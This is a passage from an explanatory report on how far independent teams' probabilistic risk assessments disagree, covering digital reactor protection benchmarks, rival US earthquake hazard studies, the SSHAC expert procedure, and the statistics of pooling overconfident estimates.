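| GRS | 460 | 6.68×10⁻⁵ | 3.21×10⁻⁴ | 1.64×10⁻⁷ |
| KAERI | 2,664 | 6.28×10⁻⁵ | 2.38×10⁻⁴ | 3.26×10⁻⁷ |
| NRG | 5,546 | 7.78×10⁻⁵ | 5.40×10⁻⁴ | 3.40×10⁻⁷ |
| ÚJV | 5,857 | 7.30×10⁻⁵ | 4.50×10⁻⁴ | 1.20×10⁻⁷ |

The level of detail made little difference to the results. EDF and VTT did much of the work in spreadsheets and put only a few dozen events in their main models, yet their core damage frequencies were within 1 per cent of KAERI's.

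The core damage frequencies also understate how much the teams' own results differed, because they all include the same mechanical part. The digital system alone contributes between 1.2×10⁻⁵ and 2.7×10⁻⁵ per year, a factor of 2.25. If the participants had not divided the mechanical figures by 100, the shared part would have been large enough to bring all six totals within 1 per cent of each other, despite the differences between the digital models.

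The largest remaining difference came from how the teams modelled 16 identical modules that read the sensors. These can fail together in 65,535 combinations, more than the teams' PRA software could handle in practice. NRG and ÚJV used a shortcut built into their program, which treats any failure of four or more modules as the loss of all 16, and got a probability of 3.3×10⁻⁴. EDF and VTT worked through the combinations in spreadsheets and got 2.6×10⁻⁵, about a thirteenth of that. KAERI treated the modules as eight pairs and got 2.2×10⁻⁵.

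The models without the shortcut were closer in this case, because the protection system loses both subsystems only if at least six of the modules fail, and only in certain combinations. In the participants' shared data, about 60 per cent of the failures that affect four or more modules affect only four or five, so the shortcut counted many harmless failures as the loss of both subsystems. NRG and ÚJV knew that it was conservative, but a reader who saw only their totals could have mistaken the excess for a real weakness in the plant.

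The teams also read the software data in two ways. Five applied the stated failure probability to every module that contained the software. ÚJV took it as the total for a subsystem and divided it among the modules. The application software in each of the two processing stages therefore had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ under the first reading and 5×10⁻⁵ under the second. Software contributed 1.6×10⁻⁴ to the probability of losing the whole protection system under the first reading and about 6.6×10⁻⁵ under ÚJV's. Neither reading is wrong in itself, and in a real study the choice would depend on what the person who supplied the number meant.

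GRS also modelled common-cause failures differently. Most teams assumed that if one copy of a program failed, all the identical copies would fail too (a beta factor of 1). GRS had combined hardware and software failures before it modelled common causes, so it had to use one beta factor for both, and chose 0.042. Applying this factor to hardware raised its core damage frequency by 1.15×10⁻⁵ per year, while applying it to software lowered it by 7.5×10⁻⁶. The two effects largely cancelled out, so GRS's total was close to the others partly by accident.

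The models differ much more clearly in the causes of failure than in the totals. Software accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of the probability of losing the protection system in the models of EDF, KAERI and VTT, but for 29 per cent in NRG's, 15 per cent in ÚJV's and less than 4 per cent in GRS's. An owner who wanted to make the system more reliable would have started with the software under the first three models and with the hardware under the other three.

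The participants then adjusted each total for the differences they had identified, using the most common choice as the standard. After the adjustment, all six core damage frequencies were 6.28×10⁻⁵ or 6.29×10⁻⁵ per year. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says this agreement gives confidence that the modelling approaches are consistent. The agreement shows that the participants had found the sources of essentially all their differences, which the participants in the first ammonia exercise, for example, never did. But the most common choice is not necessarily the right one, as the Agency points out.

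### What the shared assumptions hide

When the teams treated the two subsystems as fully independent, the probability that the shutdown signal fails dropped by a factor of between about 700 and 4,000. The reason is simple. In VTT's model, a safety signal that relies on one subsystem alone fails with a probability of 5.03×10⁻⁴. If the shutdown signal needs either of two such subsystems and they fail independently, the probability of losing it is:

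(5.03×10⁻⁴)² ≈ 2.5×10⁻⁷

KAERI and NRG got somewhat higher results because they assumed that the tests would detect a fault in both subsystems or in neither.

If only some teams had assumed independence in the final round, the estimates for the shutdown signal could have ranged from 1.2×10⁻⁷ to 5.4×10⁻⁴, a factor of 4,500, compared with a factor of 2.3 in the published results. Most of this disagreement would not have shown in the core damage frequency, because assuming independence lowers it only to about 5.1×10⁻⁵ per year, almost exactly the shared mechanical part.

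Real subsystems probably lie between the two extremes. Porthin and colleagues argue that a beta factor of 1 for the operating software could be too cautious, because the subsystems run different functions and engineers can vary the timing of their programs. But the teams mostly assumed that the application software that checks the measurements could never fail in both subsystems at once, which is optimistic. The hardware figures for common cause failure came mainly from experience with analogue equipment, and there is little data for large groups of any kind.

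The software failure probabilities are just as uncertain. There is no agreed method for estimating them, and analysts usually rely on standard values or expert judgement, so all six teams could have agreed on a figure that was badly wrong. If the application software failed once in 100 demands instead of once in 10,000, failures of the voting software alone would add about 5×10⁻⁴ per year to the core damage frequency, roughly eight times most teams' totals.

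Testing also affects the results. In VTT's model, removing the daily automatic test nearly doubled the probability that the shutdown signal fails, from 2.4×10⁻⁴ to 4.6×10⁻⁴, because many faults then stayed hidden until the six-monthly test. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the share of faults a test would detect is often not easy to find in design documents.

DIGMAP is therefore good evidence that experienced teams can reach nearly the same result using very different methods once they share assumptions and data, but it tells us little about how closely they would agree on a real plant. The first comparison gives a better indication of that, although even then the teams were using common failure data.

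### The Agency's later benchmarks

A follow-up exercise, DIGMORE, uses a more realistic version of the plant that adds a second protection system of a different design, a hard-wired backup, and equipment that selects which command a pump or valve follows when several systems send one. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that five organisations modelled it in two phases, in 2024 and 2025. As of July 2026, the exercise was in its final reporting phase, and the Agency's nuclear safety committee was due to endorse the results by the end of the year.

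VTT has already published its own model in *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture* (2025). In this model, the digital systems contributed little to the overall risk, partly because of simplifications in the reference plant. Their most important failures were false signals that stopped the main water supply and started the accident, a type of failure that DIGMAP had left out. Among failures of the safety functions, the equipment that chooses between commands mattered most because it had the least redundancy and variety.

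VTT's comparison with the other teams also showed that the beta factor, which analysts usually consider cautious, can be too optimistic when two failures are enough to disable the system. Suppose each of eight components fails from a shared cause with probability 0.001. If every shared cause disables all eight, as the beta factor assumes, the system fails with probability 0.001. If each cause disables only two, there must be more separate causes to produce the same number of component failures, and the probability of system failure rises to 8 × 0.001 / 2, or 0.004.

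EDF had found a related effect in DIGMAP. When it assumed less dependence between the programs for different safety functions, its estimate of core damage frequency rose from 6.84×10⁻⁵ to 7.31×10⁻⁵ per year. The plant needed several of these functions to work, so separate faults created more ways to lose one of them.

The Agency has also run a benchmark on Level 3 PRA, which estimates the harm outside the plant. It began in late 2023, and the safety committee endorsed the report in June 2026. Six organisations from five countries, each using a different computer code, calculated the consequences of the same imaginary release of radioactive xenon, iodine and caesium over flat ground. They covered 12 kinds of weather and distances from 183 metres to 100 kilometres.

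Dang and colleagues report that the codes' predictions of how the release would spread agreed well in unstable air, which mixes it quickly, and less well in stable air. Doses from eating contaminated food varied most, because the codes used different assumptions about how radioactivity moves through the food chain. Estimates of the final health risk varied more than the results of earlier steps, because they combined the differences in spread and dose with national differences in the factors that convert a dose into a risk.

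The results also depended significantly on how the users interpreted the task and chose their inputs. As the participants clarified the task over three rounds of calculation, the results moved closer together. But as at Halden, the organisers could not fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of its users.

The Agency's next planned benchmark concerns dynamic PRA, in which analysts simulate how an accident develops over time instead of laying out its branches beforehand. These simulations produce large amounts of data but no minimal cut sets, so analysts have more difficulty seeing which failures matter most. The exercise will focus on how they draw conclusions from the output.

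## Two rival estimates of earthquake hazard at American reactors

Two American studies in the late 1980s estimated earthquake hazard at many of the same reactor sites. Unlike the Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmarks, they had no organisers to set a common task. Each group chose its own method and experts, and nobody had planned how to trace the causes if their answers differed.

### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

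Earthquakes vary in size, so a PRA needs more than one frequency for them. Analysts use a seismic hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of shaking above each level at a site. They often measure shaking by peak ground acceleration, expressed as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the calculation. Analysts divide the region into source zones and estimate how many earthquakes of each size a zone produces per year. A ground-motion model then gives the chance that an earthquake of a certain magnitude and distance shakes the site harder than a level a. The frequency of exceeding a is a sum over the zones:

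λ(a) = ν₁P₁(a) + ν₂P₂(a) + …

Here ν is the yearly number of earthquakes in a zone that are large enough to matter, and P(a) is the share of them that produce shaking above a at the site. Suppose a nearby zone has one such earthquake every 20 years, and one in 500 of these produces shaking above 0.2g at the plant. The zone contributes 0.05 × 0.002, or 10⁻⁴ per year. If a distant zone has one such earthquake every two years but only one in 10,000 produces shaking above 0.2g at the plant, it adds 5×10⁻⁵ per year.

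Large earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, so experts disagree about both factors. Analysts therefore calculate many curves and report percentiles. The table shows some of the results for the Arkansas reactor site from Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*.

| Acceleration exceeded | 15th percentile (per year) | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
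|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05g | 7.8×10⁻⁵ | 5.4×10⁻⁴ | 1.3×10⁻³ | 2.0×10⁻³ |
| 0.15g | 6.0×10⁻⁶ | 5.6×10⁻⁵ | 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 3.0×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.31g | 7.8×10⁻⁷ | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 4.9×10⁻⁵ | 7.4×10⁻⁵ |
| 1.02g | 2.6×10⁻⁹ | 1.7×10⁻⁷ | 1.7×10⁻⁶ | 2.1×10⁻⁶ |

The range widens as the shaking gets stronger. The 85th percentile is 26 times the 15th at 0.05g and 800 times the 15th at 1.02g. Over the same span, the mean goes from about twice the median to ten times the median.

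### Livermore and EPRI

The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre in California, to estimate the earthquake hazard at all 69 operating reactor sites east of the Rockies. It also recommended that the industry do an independent study, and a group of utilities paid EPRI to do one, which covered 56 of the sites. Both sets of results came out in 1989.

Livermore consulted eleven seismicity experts, who each mapped source zones and estimated earthquake rates, and five ground-motion experts, who each supplied several models. It calculated the hazard for each of the 55 pairings of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert. EPRI sorted its earth scientists into six teams, but its own analysts developed and weighted the ground-motion models. Livermore's results therefore included the disagreement among outside ground-motion experts, while EPRI's reflected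 one group's view of ground motion.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which needed hazard estimates for its own nuclear sites, compared the two in *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1996), a standard first approved in 1992. The medians were close. DOE found that at the typical reactor site, Livermore's median frequency of exceeding 0.2g was 1.67 times EPRI's. Excluding one of Livermore's ground-motion experts, identified only as Expert 5, lowered the ratio to 1.06. The average ratio across all sites was higher, at 2.78 with Expert 5 and 1.69 without, largely because of sites on the Gulf Coast.

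A twofold difference in frequency also has a fairly small effect on a plant's design. The designer picks a frequency and reads off the acceleration the plant must withstand. The engineer C. Allin Cornell wrote in an appendix to DOE's standard that a factor of two in frequency changes that acceleration by only about 20 per cent.

The means were much further apart. DOE describes the gap between them at its Savannah River site as "extreme", although the medians there were generally consistent. DOE could not ignore the gap, because its safety rules called for mean estimates.

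### How a wide range raises the mean

A mean depends heavily on the highest estimates in the set. Cornell's appendix gives a way to see how much this mattered. With Expert 5 left out, Livermore's 85th percentile for peak acceleration was typically 7 times its median, and EPRI's was 3.5 times. With Expert 5 included, Livermore's figure was 13. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, these ratios determine how far the mean lies above the median:

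mean / median = exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(85th percentile / median) / 1.036

The mean comes out at about 2.1 times the median for EPRI, 5.8 times for Livermore without Expert 5, and 21 times with him. Even if both studies had the same median, Livermore's mean would be about ten times EPRI's, or about three times without Expert 5. The calculation is rough, but it fits another DOE observation, that Livermore's mean generally lay above its 85th percentile.

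One expert can dominate a panel's average. Suppose four experts put a frequency at 10⁻⁵ and a fifth puts it at 10⁻³. With equal weights, the mean is 2.1×10⁻⁴, which is 21 times the four experts' estimate and about one-fifth of the outlier's. Budnitz and colleagues warn that averaging this way may produce an answer that nobody on the panel considers representative, and say this had happened in some studies.

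DOE's working group concluded that the studies differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty. Their experts and inputs overlapped considerably, so the close medians are not fully independent. The group advised analysts to combine the two medians, leaving out Expert 5, and multiply the result by 1.65 or 1.80 to approximate a mean, rather than use either study's mean curve directly.

DOE removed Expert 5, who raised the hazard estimate most, because he had since changed his own model and preliminary new results for Savannah River were closer to the version without him. Removing an expert only because he raises the estimate most is dangerous, since he may be right. The group did not treat the lower study as correct either. A comparison with historical earthquakes suggested that some of EPRI's teams had underestimated how often earthquakes occur.

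### Asking the same experts again

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts, this time mostly through interviews and meetings instead of questionnaires. It had found a fault in one of its original questions. Seismologists describe the earthquake rate in a zone with a straight line:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. The questionnaires had asked for a and b, each with its own uncertainty. But a and b are usually linked, because a steeper line has to start higher to fit the same records.

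In a hypothetical zone, the records clearly show one earthquake a year of magnitude 4 or more. An expert thinks b lies between 0.8 and 1.0, which means a must lie between 3.2 and 4.0. If the analyst pairs low a with low b and high a with high b, the line gives one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 250 to 1,000 years, a factor of four. If the analyst treats a and b as independent, some simulations will pair high a with low b or low a with high b, and the range widens to between one in 40 years and one in 6,300, a factor of about 160. Those extremes don't reflect the expert's view, and they contradict the records, since they imply either about six earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year or one every six years.

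In the new interviews, Livermore asked the experts for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, one small and one large, and gave them plots of the observed record. Their uncertainty shrank markedly, while their preferred values hardly changed. Sobel reports that the mean frequency of exceeding 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site, and that this brought Livermore's estimates closer to EPRI's.

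The new seismicity answers alone reduced the mean by a factor of about five. The effect of the new ground-motion answers ranged from no reduction to a tenfold one. Expert 5 therefore accounted for only part of the excess, and at some sites the ground-motion judgements may have contributed little to it. The fivefold drop is also better evidence that the way experts are questioned affects their answers, because the ground-motion experts had attended a workshop on recent research and some of their revisions probably reflected new knowledge.

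The JRC studied the choice of elicitation method more systematically in an exercise on severe accidents, where analysts rely on experts because they have little data on what happens after a core melts. *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2* (Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues, 2001) describes how participants used five structured methods to estimate the same parameters. The organisers designed their own measures for comparing the methods. Unlike Livermore's second round, this design let them compare several complete procedures on one question. A second phase, on how experts develop an accident scenario, reached only a preliminary stage. The exercise therefore dealt mainly with estimating values for a question that was already defined, whereas teams in the other exercises often disagreed about the question itself.

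### The SSHAC procedure

Studies in the early 1990s did not fully explain the differences between the Livermore and EPRI estimates. In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which included Cornell, to recommend a better method. Its members, Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that differences between hazard studies came from procedure more than from earth science. This was a judgement based on their experience of many projects rather than a full diagnosis of the Livermore-EPRI disagreement, because they had deliberately not searched the two studies for errors.

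The committee's main remedy was to separate experts' roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, as scientists normally do. An evaluator must weigh all the credible models, including those of rivals, and say how much support each deserves. An expert on an evaluation panel who gives all the weight to their own model is still acting as a proponent. Resource experts supply knowledge of a data set or a site. The same person may take different roles at different times, but everyone must know which one applies.

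The study level determines how many people take part. The committee's example is a bridge in southern Illinois, near a valley where one researcher believes that large earthquakes strike every 250 to 500 years. In a Level 1 study, an analyst called the technical integrator reads the literature and decides how much weight to give this view. At Level 2 the integrator also contacts the researcher and others who know the region. At Level 3 the integrator brings experts with opposing views together at workshops and questions them. At all three levels the integrator evaluates the views and takes responsibility for the result. At Level 4 a panel of experts evaluates them, and a facilitator runs the panel's discussions and combines its members' assessments. Independent reviewers check every study, and at the higher levels they preferably do so while it is still under way.

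The panel's task is to represent the range of views that informed specialists could defend, and how much support each has, so its members do not have to agree on which model is right. Analysts now call this the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its outer limits. Experts can agree on this distribution of views more easily than on the science. In one of the committee's workshops, experts who would each have picked a different ground-motion model gave very similar weights to the models in the full set.

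The same aim is also a reason to reduce an outlier's weight. Equal weights give each member of a five-person panel a fifth, but if the outlier would still be alone in a community of nine, the fair weight is a ninth. In the earlier example, this lowers the mean from 2.1×10⁻⁴ to 1.2×10⁻⁴. If the outlier would be alone among a hundred, the mean falls to 2×10⁻⁵. The result therefore depends on how many specialists share the extreme view, and a small panel can only guess that number. The whole community may also be wrong, and reweighting its members cannot rule that out.

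### Are the newer studies more stable?

The committee set itself two tests. Groups that applied the method independently should get results with overlapping uncertainty ranges, and a result should hold for five to ten years unless important new information appears.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, compared 30 site studies, of which 14 followed the SSHAC guidelines. They measured the spread of each study's estimates of ground shaking at a fixed frequency. In most, the 84th percentile was roughly 1.8 to 3.3 times the 16th. The study level made little difference to the spread. Level 3 studies had slightly wider ranges than studies outside the SSHAC system. Their ranges were also more alike, but two outliers explain much of that contrast. One is Livermore's revised estimate for the Vogtle plant in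 Georgia, where the ratio for peak acceleration was about 6 even after the new interviews.

At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned site of a nuclear waste store, the range grew when a Level 4 study replaced a preliminary one. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas attribute this to a fuller treatment of uncertainty, which suggests that the earlier range was too narrow. But similar widths don't show that two teams would agree about one site, because two equally wide ranges can be centred on very different values. Analysts may also have learned what width reviewers expect, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn against anchoring on earlier studies.

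NRC's *Issue 199* records that the reference probability for 29 sites in the eastern United States, a median yearly chance of exceeding the shaking they were designed for, rose from 10⁻⁵ to about 6 or 7×10⁻⁵ in preliminary results from 2004. The main cause was new ground-motion modelling. The increase was far larger than the typical gap between the Livermore and EPRI medians, so the closeness of those medians was a poor guide to how much the estimates could still change.

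In 2012 the NRC, DOE and EPRI published a joint model of the region's earthquake sources, built using the SSHAC Level 3 procedure. According to Power Magazine, the model took four years and $7 million and drew on earthquake data from 1568 to 2008. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that it would generally give higher likelihoods of strong shaking than the earlier models. The increase doesn't count against the SSHAC procedure, because the data were new and the models that the joint model replaced were older than the SSHAC guidelines.

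The joint source model has remained in use beyond the committee's target of five to ten years. The NRC revised its SSHAC guidance in 2018, and its *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* lists hazard updates for individual sites issued from 2023 to 2025. For these updates, NRC staff kept the 2012 source zones but replaced the ground-motion model. The test of independent groups is harder to apply now that the regulator and the industry share a source model.

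## Analyst error or honest uncertainty

Livermore and EPRI disagreed partly because nobody knew how strongly eastern earthquakes would shake the ground, and partly because one of Livermore's questionnaires was flawed. Most of the other exercises show a similar mixture of uncertainty and error. The two call for different remedies, so anyone using an estimate needs to know which contributed more to the disagreement.

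### The exercises side by side

Unless a cell gives another measure, the spreads in the table are ratios of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| Exercise | Teams | What they assessed | Initial spread | Spread after organisers fixed assumptions | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ispra, human reliability | 15 | Staff errors on a reactor's feedwater systems | Not comparable, because teams analysed different errors | Several orders of magnitude in many cases | Task definition, depth of analysis, choice of numbers from one handbook |
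| ASSURANCE | 7, of which 6 gave frequencies | Eleven accidents at an ammonia store | 12 to 25,000 (median 150) | 6 to 14,000 (median 44) | Accident definition, plant facts, failure data |
| Halden simulator study | 13 | Control room crews' errors in two kinds of accident | About 10 to 100, without the two extreme estimates | No such round | Judgement of how hard a task was, choice of method |
| US simulator study | 9 | Crews' errors at an American plant's simulator | 10 to 30 for most tasks, 1,000 for the easiest | No such round | Vague guidance, time estimates, credit for recovery |
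| HyQRA | 9 | An imaginary hydrogen filling station | Not comparable | For one leak, 1.7 for flow rate and 60 for explosion pressure | Different kinds of result, ignition, strength of a container |
| DIGMAP | 6 | A digital reactor protection system | "Extreme", with no figures given | 2.3 for loss of the shutdown signal | Grouping of components, a software shortcut |
| Livermore and EPRI | 2 studies | Earthquake hazard at American reactors | 1.7 between medians at a typical site, very roughly 10 between means | Means moved closer after new interviews | Wording of questions, ground-motion experts |

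The number of teams differs between exercises, so the ratios are hard to compare directly. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, the median ASSURANCE ratio corresponds to an error factor of about 26 before the organisers fixed assumptions and about 12 afterwards. The error factor is about 4 to 7 for most tasks in the US simulator study and about 1.7 for DIGMAP's final round. The DIGMAP teams shared their failure data, so their closer agreement doesn't mean that digital systems are easier to assess than ammonia stores. In the simulator study, the spread of estimates for difficult tasks is also limited because no probability can exceed 1.

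### Sorting the causes

One way to tell analyst error from honest uncertainty is to show two teams where their analyses differ and see whether either withdraws its figure. A team that does so had made a mistake. For example, the DIGMAP teams that confused failures per hour with failures per demand corrected their models as soon as they noticed.

Sometimes two teams find that they answered different questions, so neither withdraws anything. This happened with the "catastrophic rupture" of the ammonia tank, where teams differed over whether the concrete wall would hold. The task definition was at fault, and the organisers can correct it without new knowledge about tanks.

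In other cases both teams understand the question and can defend what they did. One such modelling choice was whether a single cause could disable both halves of the digital protection system, which changed the probability of losing the shutdown signal by a factor of 700 or more. Teams can also defend different choices of data. Two ASSURANCE teams took the rupture rate of a four-inch pipe from the same source, yet Lauridsen and colleagues list 3×10⁻⁷ per metre per year for one and 3.4×10⁻⁸ for the other, a ninefold difference.

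The remaining disagreement comes from real ignorance, which discussion can't resolve without an experiment. The clearest example in ASSURANCE was the share of spilled ammonia that evaporates from water.

Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the physical phenomena were well understood, with few exceptions, and that definitions and input assumptions were probably the most important source of uncertainty.

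That suggests the ASSURANCE spread was mostly avoidable, but the method favours this conclusion because organisers look for causes only where teams differ. If all the teams fill a gap in their knowledge with the same assumption, the gap produces no spread and the organisers don't count it. An ammonia store is also a familiar kind of plant, and lack of knowledge would presumably matter more for a new technology.

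In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) propose a scale for comparing the uncertainty caused by analysts' errors with the uncertainty caused by limited knowledge within a single analysis. At the lowest level, the report is too incomplete for anyone to tell how the analysts reached their result. At level two, the uncertainty from flaws in the work greatly exceeds the uncertainty about the plant. At level three the two are about equal, and at level four most of the remaining uncertainty comes from limited data and scientific knowledge. They call the scale a hypothesis that still needs testing. Even so, it shows why a wide spread in results can't be treated as honest uncertainty until someone has checked the analyses for flaws.

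### What kind of claim a probability makes

Two teams may correct every mistake, agree on the question and still produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100. Whether this disagreement is a fault in their work depends on what probability means.

In *Risk Analysis Foundations*, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) treat a probability as a statement of the assessor's own uncertainty. On this view, an engineer who gives an accident a probability of 0.1 is as uncertain about it happening as about drawing one particular ball at random from an urn of ten. They write this as P(A|K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K, which includes data and assumptions. A probability of this kind has no true value that the engineer could get wrong.

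The case for this view is strong. If one engineer has seen drivers pull away with the unloading arm still attached and another hasn't, they should give different probabilities. Forcing them to agree would discard what the first engineer knows. Frequencies are different, because analysts can count how often a pump fails over many starts. But Aven and colleagues say that analysts have to justify assuming a true frequency exists, and can do so only where a situation repeats.

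Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, argue that the tests of a good analysis depend on its aim. Rae and colleagues quote two of their criteria for validity. One requires the numbers to be close to the true risk. The other requires the probabilities to adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty, so two teams could give different answers and both meet it. Rosqvist, in *On the validation of risk analysis*, partly agrees with Aven and Heide's criteria but would interpret some differently, especially for rare accidents with severe consequences.

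On the opposing view, risk assessment is a form of measurement. Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, describes reliability as the consistency of the "measuring instrument", which includes the analysts as well as their methods. If the result changes whenever another competent team does the assessment, the instrument is unreliable.

Rae and colleagues argue that a method can't be accurate unless it is precise, and can't be precise unless different people who use it get similar results. They cite three sets of benchmark exercises, including the ammonia exercises, in which estimates commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude. They find no studies that contradict these results, and conclude that the estimated total risk is not accurate enough for the decisions people base on it.

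How accurate a risk estimate has to be depends on the decision. In their example, an aircraft system is allowed at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per flight hour, and the analysts estimate 8×10⁻⁷. An error of 25 per cent would be enough to hide a violation. If the estimate were 10⁻⁹, the failure rate would still be below the limit even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100.

Rae and colleagues overstate their case a little when they say the teams estimated the likelihood of the same event, since the ASSURANCE teams often had different events in mind. But this only partly defends the method, because a regulator who receives one team's estimate is still exposed to all of the variation.

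The knowledge-based view also gives less protection than it seems to. Since the teams in a benchmark exercise share their documents, differences in plant information can explain only part of the spread. And a regulator can't simply accept K. Aven and colleagues say that a decision-maker has to treat the analysts' assumptions as possible sources of risk. If the only doubt is whether K is true, the probability the decision-maker needs is:

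P(A) = P(A|K) × P(K) + P(A|not K) × P(not K)

An analyst who assumes that the four pumps fail independently gets a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong, and the failure probability would then be 10⁻³, the overall probability is about 10⁻⁵. The analyst's figure was correct given K, but a thousand times too low for the person using it.

In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2004) defends the method on other grounds. He argues that its insights complement traditional safety requirements, that peer review is essential to it, and that decisions should be risk-informed rather than risk-based, so that nobody relies on the number alone. Rae and colleagues point out that he chose not to defend the total. They summarise him as arguing that putting numbers on accidents helps engineers set priorities, communicate, combine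 knowledge from different fields and see where they need more research.

On that argument, disagreement can even be useful. Rae and colleagues suggest that several analyses with very different totals might each reveal something about the plant, and that commissioning more than one could be an inexpensive way to learn. But they add that nobody has tested whether quantified analysis makes systems safer than similar work without numbers. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, likewise find that researchers have paid much less attention to the method's validity than its wide use calls for. They distinguish validating a particular analysis from gathering evidence for the method in general. A plant owner can therefore have a sound analysis even if most analyses are poor, but needs evidence about that analysis to show it.

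### Seven teams that are all too confident

Both views have to account for teams stating ranges much narrower than the disagreement between them. Suppose seven equally credible teams assess the same accident. Each states an error factor of 3, so its 90 per cent range runs from a third of its median to three times its median, a factor of 9. The seven medians span a factor of 1,000.

In natural logarithms, an error factor of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645, or about 0.67. This is the uncertainty within each team. The highest and lowest of seven random draws from a normal distribution typically lie 2.704 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation between teams is about ln 1,000 / 2.704, or 2.55. Someone who has no reason to prefer one team to another should include both:

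√(0.67² + 2.55²) ≈ 2.64

pooled error factor = exp(1.645 × 2.64) ≈ 77

If the medians are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is about 3.2 times the one below it, and no value can lie inside more than two of the seven ranges. At least five ranges therefore miss the true frequency, whatever it is. If the teams had judged their uncertainty well, fewer than one of the seven would miss on average. One or two teams may have been lucky, but they had no better grounds for confidence than the rest. All seven were overconfident, even if none made a mistake, because none allowed for the other choices competent analysts could make.

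This conclusion holds even if there is no true probability. A team that treats its estimate as a statement of its knowledge still knows, or should know, that equally informed people reach very different answers.

The wider range also raises the mean, from 1.25 times the median for a single team to about 33 times the median for the pooled distribution. The required safety margin grows too. To be 95 per cent confident that the frequency is below 10⁻⁵ per year, a regulator who trusts one team's range needs a median of 3.3×10⁻⁶ or less. With the pooled range, the median must be 1.3×10⁻⁷ or less.

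Pooling the teams' estimates makes sense only if they answered the same question. If three teams assessed a contained rupture and four assessed an uncontained one, the regulator needs a separate estimate for each, because a pooled range would not describe either accident.

### What each test can show

When organisers fix an assumption and the spread shrinks, they have found a cause of disagreement. If the spread grows, the test may still have worked, because two differences may have been cancelling each other out. For one four-inch pipe in ASSURANCE, team 3 assumed 5 metres of pipe and a large contribution from external impacts, while team 4 assumed 1,000 metres and a much lower rate per metre. These differences partly cancelled out, so the teams' first estimates were only a factor of 4 apart. When every team used 10 metres, the two estimates differed by a factor of nearly 16, although team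 3 must also have changed something else.

Repeating a method with new teams shows how much the result depends on who applies it, but this takes more teams than organisers usually have. With only two teams per method, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation between users runs from half to 16 times the observed one, assuming lognormal scatter.

Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues explain in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) in the Context of HRA Validation/Benchmarking* that the organisers of the Halden study shared every team's questions and answers with all the others, so that differences would come from the methods or the teams and not from unequal information. This also gave the teams the best chance of agreeing, so the spread at Halden may understate the spread in normal studies, where analysts who ask fewer questions know less. Forester and colleagues recommend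 a series of studies that relax such controls one at a time.

Only a comparison with outcomes can show that an estimate is accurate, and such comparisons work best for events that happen often. During the pilot phase, Forester and colleagues wrote that tasks which 20 to 50 per cent of crews fail might not be especially interesting, since most methods would predict a high failure probability anyway. The predictions for such tasks were high, but many were still too low, an error that easier tasks would not have revealed.

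For rare events, an organiser can instead test the people who make the estimates. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 expert panels, nearly all of which answered some questions whose true values the organisers knew or would learn later. The experts gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity. A well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent ranges should contain about nine of ten true values. Such an expert has only about a 1 per cent chance of missing four or more, so even ten questions can expose serious overconfidence.

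In 12 of the 45 panels, even the best expert had a calibration score of 0.05 or less, which an expert with perfectly judged ranges would get by chance at most one time in 20. A simple average of all the experts' distributions was better calibrated than the best expert in 25 panels, though it was nearly always less precise. That supports pooling the seven teams. Weighting the experts by their performance usually did better still, but Cooke and Goossens concede that experts who do well on the test questions may not do as well on the questions of interest.

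### Why agreement is weak evidence

All four experts on a panel on how radioactive material moves through soil did very badly on the test questions. Averaging their answers, or combining them in any other way, also gave very poor results. Teams can share an error, and comparing their results won't reveal it.

Suppose each team's estimate is typically off by a factor of ten (a standard deviation of 1 in base-10 logarithms), and the errors of any two teams have a correlation of 0.9. Comparing the estimates doesn't reveal the error the teams share, so the standard deviation between teams is only √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, which is a factor of about two. The estimates would mostly agree to within a small factor, even though all of them are likely to be about ten times too high or all about ten times too low.

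Adding teams helps little. If the errors of n teams have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of this many independent teams:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With seven teams and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.75. Even with a thousand teams it would stay below 2.

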